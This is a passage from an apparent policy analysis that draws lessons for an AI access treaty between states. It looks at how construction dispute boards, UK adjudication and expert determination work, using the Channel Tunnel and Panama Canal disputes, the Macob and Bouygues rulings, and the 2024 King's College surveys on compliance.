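States drafting an AI access guarantee could avoid much of the kind of litigation seen in Persero by adding a few sentences to the treaty. Those sentences would have to state that the duty to comply with the panel's decision is separate from the merits, state that a notice of dissatisfaction does not suspend that duty, and name the tribunal that can rule on a failure to comply.

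### Adjudication in the United Kingdom

British contractors rarely need to argue about any of this because the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 settles it. The Act gives a party to most construction contracts the right to refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator has 28 days from the referral to decide, up to 42 if the referring party agrees, or longer if both parties agree. FIDIC's boards have 84 days. The adjudicator's decision binds the parties until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement finally resolves the dispute. If a contract lacks these terms, a government scheme supplies them.

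In *Macob v Morrison*, in February 1999, less than a year after the adjudication rules came into force, the court had to decide whether to enforce an adjudicator's decision whose validity was disputed. The adjudicator had ordered Morrison, a main contractor, to pay its subcontractor Macob. Morrison refused, arguing that the adjudicator had acted unfairly, that the decision was therefore invalid, and that an arbitrator should rule on this before Morrison paid anything. Mr Justice Dyson ordered it to pay. If alleging invalidity were enough to stop enforcement, any losing party could allege it, and the Act would achieve very little. The judge acknowledged that many people would consider the timetable unreasonably tight and likely to cause injustice, but thought Parliament must have known this when it passed the Act.

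English courts have even enforced decisions that were plainly wrong. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), the adjudicator made an error about retention money, the part of the price that an employer holds back until the work is complete. The error meant that Bouygues had to pay Dahl-Jensen, when a correct calculation would have required Dahl-Jensen to pay Bouygues. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was still binding because the adjudicator had answered the question the parties referred, though incorrectly. Courts will not enforce a decision if the adjudicator exceeded their authority by answering a question the parties never referred, or if the procedure was seriously unfair.

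However, the court suspended payment because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation and Bouygues would probably never have recovered the money. The judges were willing to enforce a mistaken decision only if the mistake could be corrected later.

The British system is faster than the one CRW had to use, partly because the adjudicator decides sooner. The winner can also go directly to a court that has power over the loser's assets, instead of first setting up an arbitral tribunal and then asking a court to enforce its award. States can copy the short deadline but not the direct route to court, because the court would need their consent.

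### When complying first is the better rule

Whether a party should comply first depends largely on what each side could not recover later. Let *p* be the chance that the claimant is right, *H* the claimant's irrecoverable harm from waiting, and *C* the respondent's irrecoverable loss from complying when the claimant is wrong.

If the respondent waits for the final award, the harm falls on a claimant who was right, so the expected loss is *pH*. If the respondent complies first, the loss falls on a respondent who was right, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Complying first is therefore better when

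*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*H* + *C*). If the two sides are equally likely to be right, this comes down to whether *H* is bigger than *C*.

As an illustration, suppose a board awards a contractor $10 million, arbitration will take two years, and the contractor has a 60 per cent chance of winning it. While it waits for the money, the contractor borrows $10 million at 12 per cent a year, but the tribunal will award only 5 per cent interest, so it loses $1.4 million that it will never recover. It loses another $0.6 million by laying off a skilled crew and hiring a new one later. *H* is the sum of these losses, $2 million.

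The employer's position is different because, if it pays and then wins, the contractor returns the $10 million with interest. Perhaps that interest falls short of the employer's own borrowing costs by 1 per cent a year, or $0.2 million over two years. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the contractor has gone bankrupt and returns nothing, which adds an expected loss of $0.5 million. The employer's total expected loss, *C*, is therefore $0.7 million, although the payment itself is $10 million.

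| Situation | *C* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from paying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor is sound (5% risk of bankruptcy) | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | $0.28 million |
| Contractor is shaky (50% risk of bankruptcy) | $5.2 million | $1.2 million | $2.08 million |
| Contractor is shaky but provides a full bank guarantee costing $0.3 million | $0.2 million | $1.2 million | $0.38 million |

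If the contractor is financially sound, paying first is much better than waiting, and would still be better if the contractor had only a 26 per cent chance of being right. If the contractor is financially weak, the employer might never recover the money, and waiting looks better. A guarantee makes paying first better again, even if nobody refunds its cost. This is essentially the argument for the security provision in clause 21.4.

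The middle row probably favors the employer too much. A contractor that might be unable to repay often will not survive a two-year wait either. If waiting would cost it $6 million instead of $2 million, the expected loss from waiting rises to $3.6 million, and paying first is better even without a guarantee.

The test is crude in other ways too. It assumes that the claimant is either right or wrong, but CRW was entitled to only part of its claim. The estimates of *H* and *C* come from the parties, who both have reason to exaggerate. The test also treats the length of the arbitration as fixed, which makes waiting look better than it is, because a respondent that is allowed to keep the money has an incentive to prolong the arbitration.

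The result depends most on whether compliance can be reversed. A payment is among the most reversible things a board can order. If a board wrongly orders a contractor to demolish a finished wall, *C* includes the cost of the wall and the months it takes to rebuild it.

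## Dispute boards on the Channel Tunnel and the Panama Canal

Dispute boards on the Channel Tunnel and on the Panama Canal's third set of locks each ordered an employer to pay its builders large sums, and arbitrators later reversed both decisions. In each case the employer paid while it challenged the decision. The tunnel's builders threatened to stop work, and the locks' builders stopped. These were contract disputes with private builders, not disputes between states, although the employer in Panama was a public body.

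### The Channel Tunnel's panel of experts

In August 1986 Eurotunnel, a company with a concession from the British and French governments, hired Transmanche Link (TML), a consortium of five British and five French construction companies, to design and build the Channel Tunnel. Lord Mustill described their contract and the dispute that followed in the leading judgment in the House of Lords' *Channel Group v Balfour Beatty Ltd* (1993).

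Under clause 67, any dispute during the works went first to a panel of three independent experts, which functioned as a dispute board. The panel had 90 days to decide. Both sides had to carry out a unanimous decision at once, unless arbitrators later revised it. A dissatisfied party had another 90 days to give notice of arbitration, and if neither side did so, the decision became final. Three arbitrators would then hear the dispute in Brussels under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), and they could consider evidence the panel had not seen. TML had to keep working in the meantime.

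FIDIC's current contracts are similar, except that only a majority of the board has to agree. On the Channel Tunnel, a single dissenting expert could leave a claimant with nothing to enforce until the arbitration ended.

### The quarrel over the cooling system

The original contract covered the design of a cooling system but not the system itself, because nobody expected the tunnel to need one when it opened. It did need one, and in April 1988 Eurotunnel confirmed an order for the whole system. The two sides never agreed on a price, so Eurotunnel provisionally paid TML its actual costs plus a margin. By the end of 1990, TML valued the work at £112 million, excluding the cost of delay and disruption, while Eurotunnel valued it at £78 million, including those costs.

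In March 1991 Eurotunnel ended the stopgap and began to pay what it thought the work was worth. By September it had paid about £17 million less than TML had asked for. Either side could have taken the valuation to the panel, but neither did. If TML had referred it as soon as Eurotunnel changed the payments, a decision would have been due by mid-June.

Instead, TML threatened in a letter of 3 October 1991 to suspend all work on the cooling system unless Eurotunnel paid the bills for it in full, pending a final price, by Monday 7 October. TML confirmed its position on 14 October, and on the same day Eurotunnel asked the High Court in London for an injunction to keep TML working.

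The contract applied the principles common to English and French law and, where there were none, general principles of international trade law. Both sides accepted that this trade law included *exception d'inexécution*, which allows one party to withhold performance while the other is failing to perform. Clause 67 said that the contractor had to proceed with the works "in every case", but the parties' legal experts disagreed about whether this excluded the doctrine, and about whether the facts justified using it.

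### Why the House of Lords refused an injunction

In November 1991 Mr Justice Evans was ready to grant the injunction, and held back only because TML undertook to give 14 days' notice before stopping work. Two months later, the Court of Appeal halted Eurotunnel's action and held that it had no power to grant an injunction. On 21 January 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

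The judges halted the action because both sides were large companies that had chosen their procedure with care. The companies must have seen the weaknesses of a two-stage process and still preferred it to the English or French courts. Lord Mustill thought it "quite beside the point" that Eurotunnel now found the process too slow.

The judges held that an English court can grant an injunction to protect a foreign arbitration if it has jurisdiction over the defendant, so the Court of Appeal had been wrong about its powers. But they refused to grant one because an interim order would in practice have settled the dispute. Eurotunnel wanted TML to be made to keep working until the panel and the arbitrators had ruled, and it would be asking them to order the same thing. By the time they ruled, the work would be nearly finished and they would have little left to decide except damages. Lord Mustill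 added that if any court was to step in, the natural one was in Belgium, where the arbitrators would sit. Eurotunnel had apparently not applied there.

Refusing an order can also settle a matter, which weakens this reasoning. The judges assumed, with some scepticism, that TML would stop work at once and further endanger a financially troubled project. If it had, a ruling in Eurotunnel's favour a year later would also have been worth little. Mr Justice Evans evidently gave this risk more weight than the judges in the House of Lords, who put more weight on the parties' choice of who should decide.

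### A threat to stop work while a panel is available

Eurotunnel probably chose the slower route by going to court instead of to the panel. If it had gone to the panel on 14 October 1991, a decision would have been due by 12 January 1992, ten days before the Court of Appeal ruled and a year before the House of Lords did. Lord Mustill remarked that even the arbitration would comfortably have finished by then.

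Still, a panel with 90 days to decide is little help against a four-day ultimatum. Clause 67 set that period for every dispute, however urgent, so Eurotunnel went to court to seek an order within days. The House of Lords did not solve this problem. FIDIC's 2017 contracts partly solve it by letting the board order interim measures. States would need something similar, because a recipient state facing a cutoff has no equivalent of the High Court to apply to first.

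The promise to give 14 days' notice may have been the most useful result of the litigation. TML gave up almost nothing by making it, and it gave everybody time to act before any damage was done. TML never suspended the work. Its threat to do so had always been about payment, and after the panel ruled in its favour on a larger claim about money, TML told Eurotunnel that it did not intend to suspend it.

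### The panel's ruling and its reversal

The larger claim concerned all the fixed equipment in the tunnel and terminals. TML argued that the works had changed so fundamentally that the agreed lump sum no longer applied, and that Eurotunnel owed it a reasonable price instead. In March 1992 the panel ordered large extra monthly payments unless the two sides agreed on interim funding. The judgment dates the ruling nearly four months after the Court of Appeal's decision, but Eurotunnel had already asked arbitrators to reverse the ruling by then. *Tunnel payments ruling is reversed* (Harrison, 1992) reported that the order tripled Eurotunnel's payments from £25 million to £75 million a month.

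Eurotunnel paid, although it was in technical default on £6.8 billion of bank loans, and asked for arbitration on 23 April. On 30 September, 160 days later, the arbitrators set the panel's decision aside. The monthly payment fell back to £25 million. TML kept the £200 million it had received in the meantime, but the money now counted towards whatever the two sides finally agreed. According to Harrison, the arbitrators also warned the panel to take care that its decision on TML's full £1.29 billion claim would not be overturned as well.

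This mild reversal stopped the payments without requiring TML to return any money. It was possible because Eurotunnel was going to owe TML more money anyway.

The panel kept payments moving during the worst of the cost dispute, but the parties settled it themselves. In July 1993 Eurotunnel agreed to pay a further £235 million and TML agreed to hand over the tunnel on 10 December, which it did, according to The Independent's *Cost* (1994). They signed a final deal in April 1994.

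### The work stoppage in Panama

In August 2009 the Panama Canal Authority hired Grupo Unidos por el Canal (GUPC) to design and build a third set of locks. GUPC's members were Sacyr of Spain, Impregilo (now Webuild) of Italy, Jan De Nul of Belgium and Constructora Urbana of Panama. The contract followed a FIDIC form, under which disputes went first to a dispute board and then to ICC arbitration. By Panama's count, the builders made more than 20 referrals to the board and began eight arbitrations, later merged into five. That count appears in *Sacyr S.A. v. The Republic of Panama* (2025), the award in a separate investment treaty claim that Sacyr brought against Panama at ICSID, the World Bank Group body that administers such cases.

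GUPC ran short of cash early. In June 2012 it told the canal authority that the European credit crunch had left its main shareholders unable to finance cost overruns. Over 2012 and 2013 the authority gave it about $668 million of help that the contract did not require, through cash advances, early payments and postponed repayments. GUPC still announced in November 2013 that it would slow the work down, and on 5 February 2014 it stopped all work.

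Thirty-six days later the authority agreed to provide another $100 million, which GUPC had to match, and accepted the outline of a further package. Panama says the authority had little choice, because GUPC was holding the purpose-built lock gates in Italy. Sacyr blames the crisis on the authority, which it says certified too little in its monthly payments and forced the builders to take every claim to the board.

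Whoever was at fault, stopping work got the builders cash in five weeks, while the board's decision on their concrete claims came almost eleven months after the stoppage. This counts against the expectation that a board removes the temptation to use leverage. However, the money was a loan. In December 2018 an ICC tribunal ordered GUPC to repay overdue advances of $847.6 million, according to LatinNews. The Maritime Executive's *International Chamber of Commerce Dismisses 671 Million Claim* gives $847 million plus $13 million in interest. This was the largest sum in the dispute, but the order concerned debts and did not test any of the board's decisions.

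### What the board decided and what the tribunals did

In February 2011 GUPC warned the authority that the excavated basalt it was crushing to make concrete was worse than the tender documents had indicated. It also complained that the authority had taken too long to approve the concrete mix. It asked for $463 million and 265 extra days. The board granted $234 million and 176 days, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Dispute Board says Panama Canal has to pay $234m to GUPC consortium*. GUPC's chief executive said the decision recognised the merit of its claims. The head of the canal authority said the authority would study the decision before choosing its next step.

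The authority then gave notice of dissatisfaction and paid promptly. Panama says the payment under this decision was more than $200 million. Sacyr accused the authority of obstructing the board and refusing to comply with its decisions on liability, but the ICSID tribunal cited the prompt payments when it dismissed the complaint that the authority had deprived the builders of cash.

| Date | Who decided | Ruling | Effect on the board's decision |
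|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2014 | Dispute board | $234 million and 176 days for the builders, over basalt and the concrete mix | |
| July 2017 | ICC tribunal | Rejects the builders' claim for about $193 million and 247 days, over a temporary dam | Builders gain nothing by going further |
| 25 September 2020 | ICC tribunal | Builders must return about $265 million to $272 million, over basalt and concrete | Reversed |
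| May 2023 | ICC tribunal | Adds $34.9 million for labour costs; rejects a claim over the redesign of the lock gates | Increased on labour costs |
| 2023 | US appeals court | Upholds the ruling on basalt and concrete | Reversal stands |
| 2024 | US Supreme Court | Declines to hear the builders' appeal | Reversal stands |
| 31 October 2025 | Treaty tribunal | Rejects all of Sacyr's claims against Panama | Not in issue |

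Published figures for these rulings differ, mostly by small amounts. For example, the claim over the cofferdam, a temporary dam, is reported as both $192.8 million and $194 million. The builders took that claim to arbitration, so the board had presumably not given them what they wanted.

Sources also give different dates for the board's decision on the concrete. A later Seatrade Maritime article puts it in January 2016, but the ICSID award cites the decision itself, which is dated 30 December 2014.

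Reuters' *Panama Canal Authority Wins $265 Million Arbitration Case Against Expansion Project Contractor* (2020) reported the authority's figure of $265 million on the day of the September ruling, and The Maritime Executive later reported $271.8 million. The higher figure probably includes costs or interest that the tribunal settled only in its final award in February 2021. Both figures exceed the $234 million that the board had granted, which suggests that the builders had to return more than the original sum.

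Accounts of the 2023 award emphasise different parts of it. Sacyr's *GUPC to receive $35 million more from ACP* describes a unanimous decision to add to what the board had already granted for labour costs, and KHL's *Contractors win additional $34.9 million in Panama Canal expansion dispute* treats it in much the same way. The Maritime Executive's headline, apparently about the same award, presents it from the authority's side as the dismissal of a $671 million claim. Both descriptions can be true, because the builders won on labour costs but lost on the lock gates. A government decree had raised the minimum wage on the project, and the contract entitled the builders to recover the extra cost. LatinNews reported that they also had to pay $20.6 million of the authority's legal costs, which left them only about $14 million better off.

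### Why the concrete decision fell

The ICC tribunal disagreed with the builders about the contract and the suitability of the basalt. It held that GUPC was responsible for the basalt, and that nobody had led the bidders to believe the project depended on using it as the main source of aggregate. Under the contract, the authority gave no warranty about the ground data it supplied. The tribunal also found that the great majority of the basalt GUPC had excavated and processed made suitable aggregate, and that the builders should have tested it in bulk. It did not accept the builders' allegation that the authority had a secret policy of rejecting their claims.

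The reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether the board's engineering findings were correct. A board could be right that the rock was worse than expected and still have its whole decision overturned because the contract put that risk on the builder. When a board decides technical and legal questions together, an error on either can undo its decision.

The builders then learned new information about the arbitrators and challenged their impartiality before the ICC's court. The court agreed that some arbitrators should have disclosed more, but found no reason to remove any. A federal court in Florida refused to set the awards aside and confirmed them. The appeals court agreed, finding that the builders fell far short of the high threshold for overturning an award, according to Justia's *Grupo Unidos por el Canal, S.A., et al. v. Autoridad del Canal* (2023). The authority's lawyers called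 the ruling a complete victory in Vinson & Elkins' *Eleventh Circuit Enforces US$270 Million International Arbitration Award*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, according to Chambers' *International Arbitration 2025* (2025), more than nine years after the board's decision.

### Sacyr's claim against Panama

Sacyr also tried to make the dispute a matter of international law by bringing a claim in 2018 under the investment treaty between Spain and Panama. It eventually sought more than $2.6 billion. It argued that Panama had withheld information about the basalt and the earthquake loads on the lock gates, and then refused any relief when the problems appeared.

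The tribunal rejected every claim on 31 October 2025. It had already ruled that the canal authority was an organ of the Panamanian state, but held that this was not enough to establish a breach of the treaty. In the majority's view, such a treaty protects investors against the abuse of public power, and a public body that awards a contract, rejects claims and defends its budget is doing what any private employer could do. The majority added that Sacyr could not reopen points that the ICC tribunals had already decided. Wolters Kluwer's *Sacyr v. Panama and the Limits of Recasting Contract Claims* highlights Horacio Grigera Naón's separate opinion. He agreed that Sacyr should lose, but thought that a state which hides important information from bidders might breach the treaty whether it is exercising public power or acting as an employer.

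Sacyr must pay nearly $6.4 million in costs, according to Panama's lawyers, Arnold & Porter (2025). *Think Before You Elevate* (2025), a briefing by the law firm HFW, presents the case as a warning to contractors who hope for a second chance after losing under the contract. TodoAlicante (2025) reported Sacyr as saying that the result would not affect its accounts and that it would continue in another forum. Sacyr may have meant the last of the five ICC cases, which concerned delay and disruption across the whole project. That case was still pending at the time of the award, with GUPC claiming $2.4 billion and Sacyr $615 million.

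The majority's distinction would probably work against a host state in an AI dispute. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, it used a power that no private supplier has. The canal authority never took comparable action against GUPC, which is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from its contract to relations between governments.

### Did the boards fail?

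Critics of dispute boards can make a good case from these projects. The Panama board granted about half of a $463 million claim that deserved little or nothing. As a result, the canal authority was without more than $200 million for nearly six years before it won a ruling, and then spent more than three years defending that ruling in the American courts. The Channel Tunnel panel tripled the payments required of a company already in default to its banks, and arbitrators overturned the order within months. The boards also failed to prevent serious conflict. The Channel Tunnel builders threatened to stop work, and the Panama builders did stop, after which the parties in Panama went on to fight over almost everything.

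People who design dispute boards expect some decisions to be wrong. A standard FIDIC board has 84 days, while the tribunal that reversed the Panama board took years and heard far more evidence than a board normally could. A board that arbitrators never reversed would probably have to take as long as they do. It matters more whether the employer paid, whether the work continued, and whether a party that had paid too much could get its money back. The employer paid on both projects, and the tunnel and the locks are in use. TML's £200 million counted towards the final settlement, and the canal authority obtained an award for the return of its money, which courts were willing to enforce.

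The second reading seems somewhat closer to the truth. Reversals are a poor measure of a board's quality, because the parties take only the decisions they most dislike to arbitration. The Panama board also erred in both directions, giving the builders too much for concrete and too little for labour. This is consistent with honest mistakes, although a handful of cases is too few to prove it. Average compliance rates, discussed in the next section, are a better guide to how boards usually perform.

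Both reversals also concerned money, so under the expected-loss test, the employer's irrecoverable loss from complying was small compared with the sums involved. Companies with assets owed the canal authority the money, and courts could enforce the award. Eurotunnel could pay less later. A host state that restored access to an AI model under a mistaken order would have neither protection.

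## What surveys show about compliance with board decisions

Most dispute boards handle much smaller disputes than those in Panama and on the Channel Tunnel, and few people outside the projects hear about them. Surveys suggest that parties comply with most board decisions and take few to arbitration. But the surveys mainly collect impressions, and the companies that have to comply have a lower opinion of boards than the professionals who often sit on them do.

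### The King's College London survey

The *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024) contains probably the fullest evidence so far. Its four questionnaires, run between March and July 2024, covered projects from January 2018 to December 2023. The respondents it calls "individuals" were lawyers, engineers, board members and others who work with boards, and those it calls "entities" were companies and other organisations that use boards, such as contractors and employers.

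| Group | Respondents | Boards reported | Asked about compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 156 | 1,692 | Yes |
| Entities | 34 | 217 | Yes |
| Institutions, such as bodies that appoint board members | 18 | 219 | No |
| Funders of projects | 5 | 1,891 | No |
| Total | 213 | 4,019 | |

The 2024 International Dispute Board survey provides less evidence on compliance than its total of 4,019 boards suggests. King's College London's *Centre of Construction Law and Dispute Resolution publishes 2024 International Dispute Board* (2024), the announcement of 9 December, presents the survey as replacing anecdotes with data. But a handful of funders reported nearly half of the boards, and nobody asked them whether the parties had complied. Individuals and entities reported 1,909 boards, some of which may have been counted twice because the responses were anonymous. Only about 120 individuals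 and 23 entities answered the questions on compliance.

The survey's respondents chose from general options such as "always" and "most of the time", and their answers counted equally whether they had worked with one board or fifty. The survey therefore cannot show what share of decisions the parties complied with.

The survey is more informative about speed. The most common answer for the time from referral to decision was 76 to 90 days, chosen by 41 per cent of individuals and 33 per cent of entities. That range includes FIDIC's limit of 84 days. A few in each group said that boards typically took more than 240 days. Both groups thought that the complexity of the case affected the length most. Individuals ranked the members' availability second, while entities ranked the members' ability and skill second.

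### Where practitioners and users disagree

| Answer | Individuals | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Boards take steps to avoid disputes "very often" or "always" | 50% | 32% |
| Boards are "extremely useful" for avoiding disputes | 50% | 27% |
| Parties follow recommendations "always" or "most of the time" | 66% | 43% |
| Parties voluntarily obey binding decisions "always" or "most of the time" | 70% | 52% |
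| No more than a tenth of decisions go to court or arbitration | 67% | 72% |
| The later ruling is "never" or "rarely" substantially different | 79% | 68% |
| Suspected the chair or sole member of bias no more than a tenth of the time | 83% | 48% |
| Satisfied or very satisfied with how long boards take | 80% | 56% |
| Satisfied or very satisfied with the cost | 82% | 48% |

Individuals gave more favourable answers than entities to every question except the one about later proceedings. They were also more positive about boards' efforts to prevent disputes. Individuals most often said that when a board tried to prevent a dispute, the parties usually avoided it completely, while entities most often said that its scope was "relatively reduced". Neither group can be sure what would have happened without the board.

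One likely reason for the gap is that 65 per cent of the individuals had sat on a board, so many were rating their own work. Entities pay for boards and sometimes lose before them, which may make them judge boards too harshly. Very few entities responded, so on most questions a single entity's answer moves the result by about four percentage points. Even so, the entities' answers are probably the better guide, because a government in a dispute over AI access would be in much the same position as an entity.

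The answers on bias matter most for a panel that two states have to trust. Among the entities that explained their suspicions, 70 per cent mentioned a member's relationship with a party or its representatives. One entity wanted an outside body to appoint every member. It said contractors tend to accept the employer's candidate for commercial reasons, and that this candidate is often connected to the employer.

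### Binding decisions and recommendations

Parties apparently follow recommendations almost as often as they obey binding decisions. The difference is four percentage points among individuals and two respondents out of 23 among entities. Seven entities said that parties always follow recommendations, but only four said the same of binding decisions. Nazzini and Macedo Moreira conclude that boards are effective whether or not their findings are binding.

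This conclusion may be right, but the comparison behind it is weak. Some countries and contracts use boards that only recommend and others use boards that decide, so respondents may have been describing different kinds of projects. Employers may accept recommendations most readily where they are already used to doing so. One respondent preferred binding decisions because recommendations had systematically failed in Latin America.

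If "always" counts as 100 per cent, "most of the time" as 75, "sometimes" as 50, "rarely" as 25 and "never" as zero, compliance with binding decisions averages very roughly 69 per cent in individuals' answers and 59 per cent in entities' answers. The scale is arbitrary and the answers are people's impressions, but it would be hard to choose a sensible scale that brought either average close to 100.

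### Why few arbitrations do not prove compliance

Six of the 23 entities said that parties rarely or never obey binding decisions voluntarily. Yet 18 of the 25 that answered the question about later proceedings said that at most a tenth of decisions go to court or arbitration. Both can be true if some losing parties neither obey nor challenge the decision and the winners give up or settle for less. The contractor in the Persero case spent years enforcing a decision, which many companies could not afford.

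Only 9 per cent of individual respondents and 8 per cent of entities had taken part in proceedings to enforce a board's decision. Together they reported 34 proceedings. Three of the ten individuals who described the results said that enforcement succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Of the two entities that described results, one put the success rate at just over half and the other at a tenth or less.

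Parties object to board decisions much more often than they go to arbitration. In each group, 32 per cent of respondents said that parties send a notice of dissatisfaction always or most of the time. According to one respondent, most losing parties send the notice only to protect their right to arbitrate, and rarely go on to do so.

The apparently reassuring answers on reversal have a similar weakness. The question was about cases that had gone on to court or arbitration, and 108 individuals answered it, although two thirds of the individuals surveyed had seen few or no such cases. Some who said the later ruling was "never" substantially different may never have seen one.

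### The claim that nearly all disputes end with the board

Supporters of dispute boards have long said that nearly all the matters brought before them, often 98 per cent or more, end without arbitration or litigation. The claim seems to rest mainly on project records collected by the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation. Nazzini and Macedo Moreira describe the foundation's most recent data, from 2018, as covering the numbers of opinions and decisions, how many decisions the parties contested, how many went to arbitration and how many were overturned. They do not list any data on whether the losing party complied with the board.

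A percentage of this kind depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose that parties bring 100 disagreements to their boards, settle 60 with the boards' informal help, and receive decisions on the other 40. The losers object to 15 of those decisions and take four of the 15 to arbitration. An advocate could say that 96 per cent of disagreements ended without arbitration. The figure is 90 per cent for decisions, and 73 per cent for decisions that somebody objected to. All three figures are correct, but none measures compliance, because they would be the same if half the losers had refused to pay.

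Other early evidence is thin. In 2001 Kathleen Harmon invited 63 people at the foundation's annual meeting to take a survey on how well boards work, but people who attend that meeting are likely to favor boards already. The Inter-American Development Bank presented preliminary survey results in June 2023 but had not published an official report when the King's College survey came out.

### Adjudication in the United Kingdom

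Adjudicators in Britain decide far more disputes than boards do. Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, counted 2,264 referrals between May 2023 and April 2024 to ten bodies that nominate adjudicators. This was the highest number on record and 9 per cent more than the year before. King's College London's *King's publishes third construction adjudication report focusing on key trends* (2024) describes the report as the last of its project, and no later edition seems to have appeared.

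A referral does not always lead to a decision, since the parties may settle first. The trade magazine Building noted that it is unclear how many decisions adjudicators make. The count also leaves out cases in which the parties chose an adjudicator without asking one of the ten bodies.

Nazzini and Godhe used a questionnaire, completed by 166 people, to find out what happened after adjudication. Of those who answered, 52 per cent said that none of their adjudicated disputes had gone to litigation or arbitration in the past year, and 18 per cent said that fewer than 5 per cent had. Only 2 per cent said that more than half had.

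These answers are less conclusive than they sound, because about half the respondents had taken part in only one to five adjudications that year. If one dispute in ten went further, a respondent with three cases would have a 73 per cent chance of seeing none that did (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one in five did, the chance would be 51 per cent. Some disputes decided near the end of the period may also have gone to court after the respondents answered.

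Court records are firmer evidence. From October 2011, the specialist construction court in England gave 219 reported judgments on enforcing adjudicators' decisions, or fewer than 20 a year. It enforced 77 per cent of the decisions in full, 3 per cent in part and 20 per cent not at all. The loser in these cases usually thought it had a defence, so the court would presumably enforce a larger share of ordinary decisions.

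British adjudicators are also quicker than boards, though they usually take longer than the statutory 28 days. In the survey, 16 per cent of respondents said that a typical case finished within that time, 48 per cent said 29 to 42 days, and 32 per cent said 43 to 75.

### Why the figures probably flatter boards

People who answer a long questionnaire about dispute boards tend to care about them. For the British study, the researchers contacted their own networks, former students and members of the Adjudication Society, which promotes adjudication. There is also some bias in the other direction, because lawyers and arbitrators see a disproportionate number of disputes that went badly.

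Projects with boards may also be better run than projects without them. An employer that agrees to a board and pays for it is probably more willing to settle disputes. One respondent estimated that only about 40 per cent of contracts that provide for a board ever get one, because employers object to the cost. Those employers would probably be among the least likely to comply with a board's decisions, but the figures don't include their projects.

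The best way to reduce this problem would be to study projects where a lender insisted on a board, since the parties had less choice about having one. All the funders in the King's College survey had policies of including boards in at least some projects, so their answers on compliance would have been especially useful.

The cost of arbitration also makes parties accept decisions they think are wrong. Individual respondents most often reported disputes worth between $2 million and $5 million. Suppose a board orders a company to pay $3 million, and the company thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of reversing the decision. Arbitration would save it $900,000 on average, before legal costs. If it would have to spend $1 million on lawyers and experts, and could not recover that money, it will probably comply. Because the company would be complying to avoid the expense of arbitration, its payment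 is little evidence that the board was right.

### What could carry over to states

The findings on speed are the most likely to apply between states. A board usually takes about three months to decide and a British adjudicator often takes about six weeks, and both deal with complicated technical evidence. A panel of experts could presumably work as fast for two governments if it could get the evidence. Regular meetings could also apply between states.

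The similar compliance with recommendations and binding decisions is harder to interpret. States can rarely force one another to obey, so it would be encouraging if parties followed boards mainly out of respect for their members. But a contractor may accept a recommendation because it wants another contract, and an employer may do so because it is worried about its lender. Two of the four funders that answered said they were sometimes involved in board proceedings. A host state with one of the few leading AI services would have less reason to worry about future business and would probably have no lender to satisfy.

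The British results depend even more on their setting, because British courts enforce adjudicators' decisions. Many users of boards evidently want similar support. In the King's College survey, 63 per cent of entities and 58 per cent of individuals thought the industry would benefit from an international convention to help enforce board decisions.

Legal costs would also be less likely to deter a government from continuing a dispute. A few million dollars in fees matters a lot in a $3 million construction dispute, but little in one about whether a country's hospitals and banks can use an AI service.

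The most worrying comment for a treaty drafter came from a respondent that had dealt with government employers. The respondent said that a public authority will always challenge a decision against it, because officials spending public money have no power to accept a decision that is not yet final. This is one opinion, and the canal authority in Panama did pay while it challenged the board's decision. But the problem is plausible, and an AI access guarantee could reduce it by requiring each state to give a named official the legal power to comply with a provisional decision.

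## Expert determination in contracts and in treaties on shared oil fields

An expert's answer is normally final from the start, so the parties have to accept it even if it is wrong, whereas a party that loses before a dispute board can usually take the whole dispute to arbitrators. Companies agree to this because they give the expert only a narrow question. Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* (2026) mentions whether goods meet a specification, how much royalty is due, and what an interest in an oil field is worth. Some governments have also agreed to expert determination in treaties on oil and gas fields that cross a maritime boundary.

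### How an expert differs from an arbitrator or a board

Arbitrators mostly decide on the evidence and arguments the parties present. An expert can investigate, for example by testing a sample or rerunning a calculation, and can rely on professional knowledge. The expert chooses the procedure unless the contract sets one. England has no statute on expert determination, and a complaint of unfairness that might overturn an arbitration award will rarely overturn an expert's decision, as Lord Justice Thomas explained in the English Court of Appeal's *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011).

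This informality saves time and money, but it makes the result harder to enforce. An expert's decision, like a board's, normally falls outside the New York Convention, so if the loser refuses to comply, the winner has to sue for breach of contract, or go to arbitration if the contract requires it.

An expert can decide only the questions that the parties have listed, whereas a FIDIC board can take almost any dispute under the contract. English courts read arbitration clauses broadly because they assume that businesses want one tribunal to decide all their disputes. Lord Justice Thomas refused to read an expert clause the same way, because parties who appoint an expert for some questions have evidently left the rest to somebody else.

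According to Ashurst's *Manifest Error in Expert Determination*, companies increasingly use experts for larger and more complex disputes. These disputes tend to raise legal as well as technical questions, and much of the recent litigation is about the legal questions.

### When a court will set an expert's answer aside

Lord Denning stated the basic rule in a 1976 case, which the Court of Appeal quoted in Nylon. If two people agree that a valuer will fix a price, an honest valuation binds them even if the valuer made a mistake. The valuation does not bind them if there was fraud or collusion.

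The leading modern case is *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services Limited plc* (1992). The price of some shares depended on the amount of certain sales, and accountants were to determine that amount as experts. They gave a figure without reasons, and one side objected that they had left out some transactions, according to isurv's *Jones and another v Sherwood Computer Services plc*. The Court of Appeal held that the figure was binding because the accountants had done what the contract required. Lord Justice Dillon said it would not have been binding if they had departed from their instructions in a material respect, for instance by valuing shares in the wrong company.

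Courts apply this exception strictly. In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), a contract required an inspector to test a cargo of oil by a method called D1298. The inspector used D4052, which is ten times more accurate, and both sides accepted that any cargo that passed D4052 would also pass D1298, as the trade magazine Building reported. The Court of Appeal still held that the result was not binding, because the parties had agreed to accept the result of a D1298 test. A material departure from the instructions makes a determination non-binding even if it did not change the result.

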